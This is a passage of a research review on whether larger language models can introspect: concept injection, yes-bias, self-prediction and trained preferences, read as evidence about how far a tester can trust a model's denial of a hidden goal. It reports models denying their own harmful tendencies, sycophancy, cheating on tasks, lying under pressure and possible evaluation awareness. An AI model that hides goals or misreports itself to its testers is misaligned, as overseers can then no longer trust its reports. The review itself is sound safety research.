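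*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B favor "yes" even on unrelated questions. Under a strong injection at the first layer, the logit (the raw score a network gives to a possible next word) for "yes" relative to "no" rose by 3.19 when the model was asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when it was asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The model was not detecting injections, and its apparent 97% accuracy came from this general shift toward "yes".

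Hahami and colleagues then designed two tasks in which a tendency to say yes doesn't help. In the localisation task, the model reads ten numbered sentences, one of which receives the injection, and has to say which. Llama 8B reached 88% accuracy at its best setting, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other task, it had to say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, and it reached 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. They call this partial introspection. Accuracy on both tasks fell to chance when the injection came later than roughly the first third of the network, whereas detection in Opus 4.1 worked best when the injection came at the two-thirds point. These tasks may therefore measure something quite different from the detection test.

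In July 2026, Hahami, Sinha and Jain's *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* used these tasks to compare Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma 4 models with 2, 4 and 26 billion. Every model above 1 billion parameters beat chance on both tasks, and scores generally rose with size, though not at every step. For example, the three Gemma models scored about 85%, 90% and 95% on the strength-comparison task with abstract concepts.

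Those are peak scores, from the best layer and strength for each model. The averages across settings are much lower. The table gives both for Llama, along with the averages after Hahami and colleagues trained each model on the localisation task.

| Model | Best setting, 5 sentences (chance 20%) | Average over settings, 10 sentences (chance 10%) | Same average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | at or below chance | 9.6% | 60.6% |
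| Llama 3B | about 65% | 14.4% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | about 88% | 16.8% | 28.3% |

On average, the ability grows with model size only from none to very little, although growth looks rapid in the peak scores in the first column. The peaks are also unstable, because in the evaluation that produced these averages, the untrained 3B and 8B models both peaked at 100% on the harder, ten-sentence version.

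After training, the order reverses and the smallest model does best. This is partly an artefact, because training placed injections only in layers 0 to 15, which cover all of the 1B model but only half of the 8B model, while the evaluation covered all depths. Even so, brief training raised the 1B model from chance to an average far above that of any untrained model. The training carried over only weakly to comparing strengths, where the 1B model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, barely above chance.

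*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* raises a doubt about what localisation measures. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find the altered sentence from the activations of OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers publish snapshots from throughout training. After 8.4 billion tokens of training text, a tiny part of the total, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time. Even on untrained networks with random weights, a probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with one in nine by chance.

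So an injection leaves an obvious trace in any network of this design, and a model that learns to point to it has not necessarily learned to inspect anything else about itself. Still, the same experiment provides some of the cleanest evidence for a scale effect. Localisation accuracy rose from chance to nearly 90% as the amount of training grew, with network size fixed and no post-training. However, Rubin and colleagues chose the setting that suited the finished model best. With the injection at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

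### When a better prompt looks like a better model

An informal experiment on a personal blog tested six sizes of Qwen2.5 with the original yes-or-no question, using four concepts and an automated judge. Each model's score was its rate of correct detections minus its rate of failures on control trials. Scores rose from −35 percentage points at 0.5B to −13 at 1.5B, 28 at 3B, 31 at 7B and 41 at 14B, then fell to −49 at 32B.

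The largest model refused to answer on 44% of trials, typically saying that an AI has no thoughts, and the judge counted these refusals as failures. With refusals excluded, it scored 20. A version of this 32B model trained for programming never refused and scored 59. Models of the same size produced both the worst and the best results in the series, depending on post-training and on how the judge treated refusals.

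Kulveit and three co-authors tested the same programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, and found almost no detection at first. Their procedure is stricter than Lindsey's. They inject the concept only while the model processes the opening exchange, then switch the injection off and ask about it. The injection can't directly affect the answer, so the model has to recover the information from what it stored while reading. They then measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

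With only an accurate description of the experiment, that probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Without changing any of the network's weights, they then added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how information about earlier states can travel through this type of network. The probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one.

The model did not need accurate information about itself, since other prompts worked better. When the researchers falsely said that they had retrained the model's weights, the same document produced 84% balanced accuracy (here the average of the success rates on injected and clean trials), compared with 70% for the true description. A vague question about whether any concept seemed salient, padded with meaningless filler text, also reached 84%. Kulveit's team suggests that talk of manipulating a model's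 internals may trigger a denial learned in training, which a vague question avoids.

They repeated the test on two larger models. The table gives balanced accuracy for the true description of the experiment, where 50% is chance.

| Model | No document | Document on introspection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 50% | 70% |
| Qwen 72B | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 70B | 75% | 38% |

Llama 70B ranks far ahead of both Qwen models with the first prompt but last with the second. The larger Qwen model does better than the smaller one with both prompts, which fits a scale trend, but the gap is 5 points with one prompt and 19 with the other.

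### Yes-bias and uncertainty

All of this assumes that a "yes" reflects detection. Sridharan argues in *Introspection or entropy?* that it usually does not, based on tests of 14 open-weight models from five families. For each model, he compared how far an injection moved the answer about injected thoughts with how far it moved the answers to plain factual questions. The difference averaged 0.01 logits across the models, which is indistinguishable from zero. Individual models showed large effects in both directions, with no sign that larger models did better. Qwen 1.7B scored +4.14 and Qwen 32B scored −2.83.

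He argues that an injection makes a model less certain of whatever it would have said, so a confident "no" moves towards "yes" and vice versa. When he asked questions whose right answer was "yes", such as whether the Earth is round, several models did become less sure of that answer. The model then names the injected concept because the injection is still active and makes that word more likely.

Sridharan also asked about one concept while injecting another. A model that could detect its own state should say yes to a question about oceans more often when he had injected oceans than when he had injected masquerades. None of the 14 models showed a statistically significant difference.

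He also rightly points out that counting "yes" answers in Lindsey's controls can hide a shift, because the effect of a given change in logits depends on the starting gap between "yes" and "no". A shift of 3 raises the probability of "yes" from 27% to 88% if the gap starts at −1, but only from 0.005% to 0.09% if it starts at −10. The logits for a question about a flat Earth could therefore shift as much as those for the question about injected thoughts without any model ever answering "yes" to the flat Earth question.

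In a comment on the post, a member of Kulveit's team replied that the uncertainty comes largely from leaving the injection on while the model answers. With the injection off, their model still picked the right concept from a shuffled list well above chance, although it never identified cats or bread. A general loss of confidence would not produce correct choices, so this result counts against Sridharan's account of how models name the concept. Kulveit's team accepts, however, that a lingering trace of the concept could explain the choices without the model recognising it as injected.

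Sridharan's explanation also fits the largest open models badly. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injections made "yes" less likely in the middle layers, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. On the question about injected thoughts, injections made "yes" up to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no", even in trials where the model then denied noticing anything.

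### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

The models Lederman and Mahowald tested reported no injections in 80 control trials. When a concept was injected, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable answers, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4% to 32%. They named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 14% of answers and Llama in at most 13%.

When Qwen detected an injection but named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. Llama's most common wrong answer was also "apple". The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete, pleasant words. If the models had some faint sense of the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects a disturbance and then guesses its content.

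They also separated detection from naming by making the model appear to have said the concept word earlier in the conversation. This hint improved naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen but detection by at most 11.

Even the detection was imprecise. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. At one of its best settings, it agreed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injections in itself more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so some of the effect remains after accounting for this prompt-specific bias, but less than the headline rates suggest.

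Singh and colleagues asked whether the remaining effect has anything to do with internal tampering. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model that can detect only the second would score just as well as one that detects the first. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition that left the activations unchanged but opened the prompt with an instruction such as "You are obsessed with X."

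When given only the original two answers, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much like Claude. They often reported an injection when there was one and rarely did when nothing had happened. But they also reported injections on the gaslight trials. When Singh and colleagues added a third answer for manipulation through the text, Llama's accuracy was close to chance and it leaned towards answering "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the test with two answers but failed it with three.

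The two-way result alone would be weak evidence against these models, since a prompt about being obsessed with a topic does lead the model to process that topic, and "yes" is then the more sensible of the two answers. The three-way result is stronger evidence because the correct answer was among the options and the instruction about the topic was visible in the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test does not demonstrate a real internal monitor. They do not infer that the models lack introspection, since such a monitor could register a state without identifying its source.

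They also point out that, by Lindsey's measure, Llama 3.1 70B would have much stronger introspection than the Claude model he tested. Anyone who reads the yes-or-no scores as a scale trend has to explain that result. A fourth model, Qwen2.5 72B, almost never reported an injection, but in Kulveit's experiment it reached 79% to 94% with any of the added documents, so the prompt may explain its failure.

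In his December 2026 review, Shiller re-ran the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He concludes that non-introspective explanations undermine the general case for introspection, though he does not think the matter is settled. Only developers can examine the internals of the models most likely to have the ability, and Shiller thinks those developers now have to show that their models differ from the open ones. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence about scale, because the missing data are all from the largest models. Lindsey's tests do not fill it, since he ran them before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

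### What happens inside the network

The best evidence on which explanation is right comes from tracing the model's computation, which Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did for Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. Lindsey is a co-author, so the paper is not an independent check of his results, but its experiments do much more than count answers.

Macar and colleagues found a circuit with two stages. In the layers shortly after the injection, some features (patterns of activity that respond to a particular property) become active when something disturbs the residual stream. They call these features evidence carriers, and different concepts activate different ones. Later in the network, a shared set of "gate" features pushes the answer towards "no" by default. When the evidence carriers suppress the gates, the model says yes. Naming the concept depends on largely separate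 machinery in later layers, which agrees with Lederman and Mahowald.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether certain vectors simply point in a "say yes" direction. If so, reversing a vector that triggers detection should stop it from doing so. They took pairs of easily detected concepts and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23% of pairs, both directions triggered detection, so a single "yes" direction can't be the whole explanation. This result does not rule out Sridharan's explanation, since a push in either direction could also cause a general loss of confidence. The circuit itself is stronger evidence against his account, because it is the kind of separate pathway that he says real introspection would need.

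The best-supported explanation is that models learn to detect anomalies, but training also makes them less likely to report them. This explains why models detect injections that they cannot name, and why an odd prompt can trigger the same report. Yes-bias remains the better explanation for the yes-or-no answers of Llama 8B and probably of many other small models. Whether an anomaly detector counts as introspection depends on the definition. It responds to the model's own internal state, but nobody has shown that it represents that state as a state, which Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

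The circuit's origin matters more for the question of scale. Pretrained Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there had been one. Macar and colleagues also examined successive training snapshots of OLMo 3.1 32B. Fine-tuning on example answers did not produce the ability to detect injections. That ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, in which developers show the model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. Training on 5,000 such pairs was enough, and no particular subject matter was necessary, but training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability.

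Other parts of post-training hide the ability to detect internal states. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that underlies refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train it, without increasing false alarms.

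### The trend in the access rate

Size seems to matter most among the smallest models. On tests where a bias toward answering yes cannot explain success, the model with 1 billion parameters fails, while models with 2 to 3 billion beat chance. Above that, larger members of the same family tend to do better, but the gains are modest compared with what a new prompt or a little training can achieve without changing the model's size. Macar and colleagues found that Qwen3 235B kept detecting injections under a rigid answer format in which Gemma 27B stopped reporting them, which hints at a further benefit of size. These comparisons support at most a weak upward trend and give no basis for extrapolating it to frontier models.

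They suggest that *a* could change abruptly for reasons unrelated to scale. Altering an existing model's refusal training might multiply its detection rate, while strengthening that training might make a larger successor appear to know less about itself. In the models studied by Kulveit and by Lederman and Mahowald, the signal was present in the middle layers and faded in the last ones. A tester who sees only the final answer has to count this as poor access, even though the information was present in the network.

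Better elicitation can also make admissions less reliable. If the rates for Gemma applied to hidden goals, and one model in ten had such a goal, as in the toy calculation, then before the change to its refusals, a denial would lower the probability of a hidden goal from 10% to 9.0%, and an admission would be conclusive. After the change, a denial would lower the probability to 4.2%, but an admission would raise it to only 49%.

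However, there is a strong reason not to apply those rates to hidden goals. The circuit in Gemma responds to disturbances, such as an injected concept that is foreign to the conversation. A goal learned in training is part of how the model normally works, so it may not cause a disturbance to detect. A model could therefore become excellent at detecting injections and still be unable to identify its trained goals. Testing this requires asking models about behaviour and preferences they acquired in training.

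## Whether larger models know their own behaviour and preferences better

An injected concept is present in a model's activations while it answers, but a hidden goal may not be. For example, training might give a model a tendency to recommend its developer's products. This tendency affects its answers when a user asks what to buy, but its activations may contain nothing related to shopping when a tester asks about hidden goals. To answer the tester correctly, the model needs to know how it behaves in other situations.

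A model's knowledge of its own behaviour and preferences therefore matters more to the tester than its ability to notice an injected word. It is also easier to check, because a researcher can ask a model what it would do in some situation, then put it in that situation and see what it does.

*Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley et al., 2025) found that models can describe behaviours they acquired through fine-tuning. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code might describe its code as insecure. Some models also correctly reported having something like a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. But a model can describe itself accurately using only general knowledge. Its training text may already link insecure code with people admitting to writing it, so the model could produce the admission without drawing on information about itself. To rule this out, researchers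 need to compare the model's descriptions of its own behaviour with an outsider's.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) compared models' predictions about their own replies with the replies they actually gave. For example, a model sees the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and has to predict the second letter of the reply it would give if asked for the next country. It may not write out any reasoning first. The researchers then ask it for the next country in a separate conversation. If it answers "Togo", the correct prediction was "o".

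Without training, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained them on 30,000 questions about their behaviour, drawn from six datasets, and tested them on six others. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 26.4% to 48.5%.

Next, they trained each model on the same kind of facts about the other. GPT-4o, the more capable of the two, correctly predicted only 31.8% of Llama's replies, and Llama correctly predicted 36.6% of GPT-4o's. More data did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2%. In another experiment, they changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without asking it any questions about itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time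 and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

GPT-3.5, the weakest of the four models, had an advantage of less than one percentage point over outsiders. This is consistent with larger models knowing themselves better, but four models are too few to establish it.

Self-prediction also had narrow limits. Models could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or detect that an opinion would bias their answer. Training on self-prediction did not help them coordinate with copies of themselves either. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model internally simulates the start of its reply and reports a property of what it simulated. If so, it can only answer questions about short replies to a prompt it has been given. A tester looking for a hidden goal usually doesn't know which prompt would reveal it.

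### Would a close relative do as well?

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so GPT-4o may predict Llama badly just because it is a different sort of model. A near twin of Llama might do as well as Llama itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including copies of one OLMo model that differ only in their random starting weights. (Song also led the temperature study described earlier.)

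The method uses the probability that a language model assigns to every sentence. Given two sentences that differ in one word, researchers can compute which one the model gives a higher probability, and they can also ask it which is better English. If the model has privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match a nearly identical model's.

Song and colleagues compared models' answers with their probabilities, using 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed. The correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, and the answers matched a near-identical model's probabilities about equally well. After controlling for how similar two models were, they found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. The result was the same when models chose between two possible next words,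 and when the analysis covered only the largest models.

Larger models' answers agreed more closely with the probabilities of larger models in general, which Song and colleagues attribute to a better understanding of the questions. A researcher who compared each model's answers only with its own probabilities might mistake the closer agreement for growing self-knowledge.

The objection is a good one, but it does not overturn the earlier result. Song and colleagues tested models without any training in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly before that training, so the dispute is about what the training adds. *Introspective Coupling*, by Guo, Ruis and colleagues, offers some evidence that training can create a real connection between a model's explanations and its own behaviour. They trained models to explain the predictions of similar models, and the resulting explanations often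 fitted the trained model's own current behaviour better than that of the model it was supposed to describe. If the trained model had only learned facts about the other model, it should have described that model instead. The effect appeared only while the explanations used for training stayed close enough to what the trained model actually did.

The evidence from models not trained to introspect is mixed. *Me, Myself, and π* introduced Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks. In one, a model predicts a particular word of its own reply, and in another, it works out which of five similar questions produced its reply. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.021), but the comparison did not control for similarity. Larger models also did not consistently score higher. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 66.7%, just behind the leader, while Hermes 4, with 405 billion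 parameters, came last with 55.8%.

One of the tasks shows how hard self-knowledge is to isolate. GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning in writing, how it would resolve an ethical dilemma after reasoning. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. But asking for a prediction may just make a model consider the dilemma more carefully, and the same study found that this kind of prompt spreads a model's attention more widely over the text. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models learn to predict labels derived from their own hidden states. Classifiers that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well.

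If a model's self-knowledge is only knowledge of what similar models do, a tester could question a similar model instead of the one suspected of misreporting. But the similar model's answers may not be more trustworthy, since the same training could have given it the same goal.

### Using self-knowledge without reporting it

Language models are trained on a great deal of human self-description, and post-training teaches them what to say about themselves, so their self-reports may not reflect introspection. Ackerman (2025) avoided these problems in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* by borrowing methods from research on animals, which cannot describe their mental states but can act on them.

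In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should pass on the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman measured this with a partial correlation that controls for clues such as the question's topic and length. Newer models generally did better, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets. But the correlation was weak, at most 0.3 for any model on any question set. When he used the spread of a model's answer probabilities as a more sensitive measure of its uncertainty, the best model reached nearly 0.5.

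In the Second Chance Game, a model is told that it answered a question wrongly and is asked the question again without seeing its earlier answer. If it can tell what it would have said, it should now say something else. Ackerman compared how often models changed their answers in this game with how often they did so when told only that their earlier reply had been lost in transmission. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best did so only about half as often as they should have.

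These results support a modest upward trend among models released between early 2024 and August 2025, with exceptions that are hard to explain by a lack of capability. GPT-5, in its non-thinking mode, did poorly at delegating, perhaps because OpenAI's models were reluctant to hand questions even to an excellent teammate. Claude Opus 4.1 also did poorly, although it performed best in Lindsey's concept injection tests. In the Second Chance Game, only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the small GPT-4o Mini had success on both sets of multiple-choice questions that had no simpler explanation. Ackerman suspects that post-training plays a part.

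Knowing whether one can answer a question is also very different from knowing one's goals, and more recent work suggests that even this ability is patchy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly. On questions like those used in training, the predictions tracked actual accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked only how often the model repeated the same answer, so a model that kept giving the same wrong answer would have predicted that it was right.

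*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Nie, 2026) tested models on dated facts such as past stock prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% of them correctly but claimed to know only 38%, and it got 61% of the facts it said it didn't know. These figures imply that it was right about nearly everything it claimed to know, so its reports were informative, but they badly understated its knowledge. Most of the frontier models tested also understated theirs. Nobody had given them a reason to look ignorant, so testers should be cautious about treating an understated ability as a sign of concealment.

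### Preferences learned from choices alone

The clearest evidence that size matters comes from an experiment closer to the case of a hidden goal. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) gave models preferences that nobody had described to them, then asked the models what those preferences were.

Each preference belonged to a fictional character choosing one type of product, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. The researchers assigned random weights between −100 and 100 to five attributes, such as noise and price, and scored each option by adding up its attributes multiplied by their weights:

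*U*(*x*) = *p*₁*x*₁ + *p*₂*x*₂ + … + *p*₅*x*₅

Here each *x* is an attribute rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each of 100 characters, the model learned to choose the higher-scoring option from pairs of options. The training data did not include the weights, and the model could not guess them from common sense because they were random. For example, a character might well prefer a noisy machine.

Atkinson and colleagues then measured decision performance, which is the correlation between the true weights and the weights implied by the model's choices. They also measured faithfulness, which is the correlation between these implied weights and the weights the model reports when asked, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each attribute.

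Five Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, all learned to choose well when trained on random preferences, with decision performance of about 0.9. Before training, every model above 0.6B had reported preferences that somewhat matched its choices, and larger models did so more closely, probably because common sense shaped both their choices and their reports. Training destroyed this agreement, and only the 32B model began to report its new preferences accurately.

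A second run of the 32B model, with better training settings, shows how late the ability arrives.

| Training step | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model acted on its preferences quite consistently but could hardly describe them. By step 3,000, its choices had improved slightly and its descriptions had improved enormously, although no training example required a description. If hidden goals develop in the same way, a model could pursue one for some time before it could report it.

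The 0.83 figure is evidence about scale that calls for some caution, because the smaller Qwen models did not get the same search for good settings. Atkinson and colleagues found the better settings by trying 15 combinations and choosing the one with the highest average of decision performance and faithfulness. Google's Gemma 4 provides a partial check. The researchers sampled 15 training runs across a small model, E4B, and a 31B model. Only 31B runs combined good choices with faithfulness of 0.8 or more, and every other run with good choices had faithfulness of 0.3 or less.

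Another experiment shows that how well a model reports its preferences depends on which layers are trained, not only on its size. When training could change all 40 layers of Qwen3 14B, the model learned the choices but could not report the preferences. When training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it reported them much better. Training only the later layers left faithfulness at zero or below, so the improvement did not come simply from changing fewer weights.

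Atkinson and colleagues propose that a network already has machinery for putting things into words, which can use a preference only if the network stores it in an early enough layer. In the 32B model, the stored preferences did move five or six layers earlier between the two checkpoints. Nobody knows why they moved, or why larger models seem more likely to store preferences early enough.

The 4B and 8B models ended with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to run opposite to their choices. The models had no incentive to lie, though an outsider could mistake this for lying. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that small models store the preferences only in later layers, where the reports come out wrong.

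Letting the 32B model reason in writing before it reported also helped, keeping its faithfulness comparatively high even early in training. The researchers ran this only once, but the result suggests that testers should let a model reason before concluding that it lacks introspective access.

### Checking where a report comes from

Atkinson and colleagues also looked for a way to tell, without knowing the right answer, which models report their preferences faithfully. If a report comes from the preference it describes, the same parts of the network should affect both the model's choice and its report.

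The researchers trained 32 pairs of adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a fixed network. The two adapters in each pair learned the same character's preferences from the same data, but one was added to the early 32B checkpoint and the other to the late one. The researchers gradually increased each adapter's strength from zero and estimated how much each part of it contributed, first to choices and then to reports. They compared the two patterns of contributions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones.

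Faithful adapters averaged 0.34 and unfaithful ones 0.08. In faithful adapters, reports and choices both relied most on layer 38. In unfaithful ones, reports also relied most on layer 38, but choices relied most on layer 49. The researchers then switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the other task. Unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

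The scores overlap, so the method can be used to distinguish groups of models but not to judge a single model. Among 100 characters within one model, similarity was only weakly correlated with faithfulness (0.20). A low score is also weak evidence of unfaithfulness, because some faithful adapters scored low.

The test may also measure whether a model can access its preferences more than whether it reports them honestly. Atkinson and colleagues treat high similarity as sufficient evidence of a faithful report, which is reasonable for adapters with no incentive to misreport. But a model that retrieved its true preference and then stated the opposite would presumably use the same parts of the network for both tasks, so it could score just as high.

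### Dispositions that nobody trained in on purpose

Models also have tendencies that researchers did not install for an experiment, such as giving in to users who push back. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models know about these tendencies. They ran nine evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, demographic bias, cheating on tasks and lying under pressure, and asked models to predict how often they would show each behaviour in different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the model predicts how often it will abandon a correct answer in that subject when a user objects.

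The important comparison is between questions about "you" and the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The table gives the average correlation between the model's answers and its measured behaviour.

| What the model sees | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
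| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

Asking models about themselves did not improve their predictions of their own behaviour, and other models' answers predicted it at least as well. The average of how other models actually behaved, which can be calculated without asking any model for a prediction, had a correlation of 0.53 with a model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted models from records of their past behaviour better than the models did from their own records, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.19.

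On some agentic tests, where a model acts through tools over many steps, about 97% of the measurable variation was specific to one model, so there were individual differences for the models to know about. On tests of factual ability, the figure was only about 4%, because the same subjects are hard for different models. The only hint of self-knowledge was that answers based on the exact questions added a little to what could be predicted from other models' behaviour, with a partial correlation of 0.12. A good general understanding of the questions could also produce that result.

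Blandfort and Pawar tested for an effect of scale by comparing six small and mid-sized models, including Llama 3.3 70B, with three frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the frontier models (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a small improvement is still possible. The comparison also covers only four evaluations, because some frontier models behaved almost identically in every condition of the agentic ones. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether those models really are that consistent or had recognised that they were being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness.

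Where frontier models did predict their own behaviour better, they also predicted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Song and colleagues found the same pattern for grammar, where larger models gave better answers that were not specifically about themselves.

Models did answer differently about themselves on evaluations where a high rate is harmful. They estimated their own rate to be 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of AI agents in general. On a test of willingness to misuse tools, they denied any harmful behaviour when asked about themselves or any other named model, but gave graded and partly accurate answers about AI in general. So the models had relevant knowledge but did not apply it to themselves.

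This could be a trained habit of denial or an attempt to look good, and the study cannot fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting. Blandfort and Pawar tried a technique from survey research in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. This lets them count a statement they would be reluctant to admit to directly. The technique made no detectable difference, which is some evidence against deliberate concealment.

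Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models learned to predict the recorded behaviours. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training.

Models are equally vague about simpler facts. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the hidden instructions that normally include this information. They could identify their family but not their version, or whether they were the small or the large model in the range. They also underestimated their abilities. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their own scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

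A model can hardly have read about its own release before it was trained, so ignorance of its version number is weak evidence about introspection. The estimates of ability are better evidence, because these models have solved huge numbers of hard problems during training. Variengien gave them web access and coding tools to test themselves, but they barely revised their estimates. They did so mostly when a model found its knowledge cutoff and inferred that it must be a later release. He suggests that models base their view of themselves on what they have read about earlier models. His experiments were quick, but the explanation also fits the results of *Know Thyself?* (2025), in which ten models tried to recognise their own writing. They rarely beat chance, only four ever named themselves as the author, and they strongly tended to credit GPT or Claude models.

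### Two kinds of self-knowledge, or one disputed kind?

A 32B model can report random preferences with a faithfulness of 0.83, while frontier models cannot predict their own sycophancy, partly because the two experiments reward different things. Generic answers are useless when the preferences are random, so a high score can only come from what the model learned in training. For natural dispositions, a generic answer is often roughly right, and ordinary training does little to reward a model for learning where it departs from the norm.

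Blandfort and Pawar suggest that training can connect a property of one reply to a report because that property exists somewhere in the network while it produces the reply. The rate of a behaviour across many situations, however, is only a pattern in what the model does, and no single run of the network contains it. This would explain why Binder's models could predict a letter but not their own biases.

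The washing-machine experiment is a partial counterexample, since the model learned to report a set of weights that also governs many choices. But those weights are five numbers tied to a name and a type of product, while a tendency to give in to users has no such label. The prompt that asked for the weights also displayed two products to choose between. And the preferences belonged to fictional characters, so reporting them accurately could not make the models look bad, whereas a question about the models' own misconduct encourages a flattering answer.

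The two studies also cover different ranges of size. Atkinson and colleagues found a change between 14 and 32 billion parameters, while the smaller group in *Strangers to Themselves* already includes a 70B model. The ability to report a trained-in preference could therefore appear at around 30 billion parameters and not improve further in the range that Blandfort and Pawar compared. Training random preferences into frontier models of several sizes would test this directly, but no published experiment has done so yet.

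A dangerous hidden goal would, like the random preferences, come from training that rewarded certain choices without naming the goal. It would also, like sycophancy, affect many kinds of situation and look bad if the model admitted it. Model organisms are more like the random preferences, because their makers usually instil one well-defined trait through concentrated training. High access rates in model organisms could therefore overstate how well a model would know a goal it had picked up by accident.

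### How far access to goals grows with scale

The value of *a* probably rises with model size for preferences that training instils through many consistent choices. Results from two model families support this, and the late jump in the 32B model suggests that the rise can be sudden. However, *a* can't safely be inferred from size alone, because in the layer-freezing result, whether the same 14B network could report its preferences depended on where training had stored them. A developer might raise *a* without making the model larger by controlling which layers change during training.

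No study here has detected that larger models know their broad dispositions better, and frontier models' descriptions of themselves remain mostly generic. In the toy calculation, generic answers make the warning rate *s* equal to the false-alarm rate *f*, so the tester learns nothing from a denial. A bias towards flattering answers does not change this, because it makes admissions rarer whether or not a model has a hidden goal.

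Measuring the behaviour of the model, or of a closely related model, is better than asking the model about itself. When neither can be measured, Blandfort and Pawar recommend showing the model the exact situation and asking what AI agents in general would do. The answer will be about as accurate as one about itself and less flattering, but it cannot reveal a goal that is peculiar to this model.

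## Whether larger models misreport more often when they have a motive

Even a model that can describe its hidden goal perfectly may deny having it. To measure the misreporting rate *m*, a researcher has to know what the model believes and give it a reason to say something else. This is difficult with hidden goals because it is rarely clear what a model can tell about its own goals. Most researchers have therefore studied lies about ordinary facts, where they can usually find out what the model believes by asking a neutral question.

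### How MASK tells a lie from a mistake

A false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie, so a benchmark that only counts false answers makes better-informed models look more honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing what a model says under pressure with what the same model says when it has no reason to lie.

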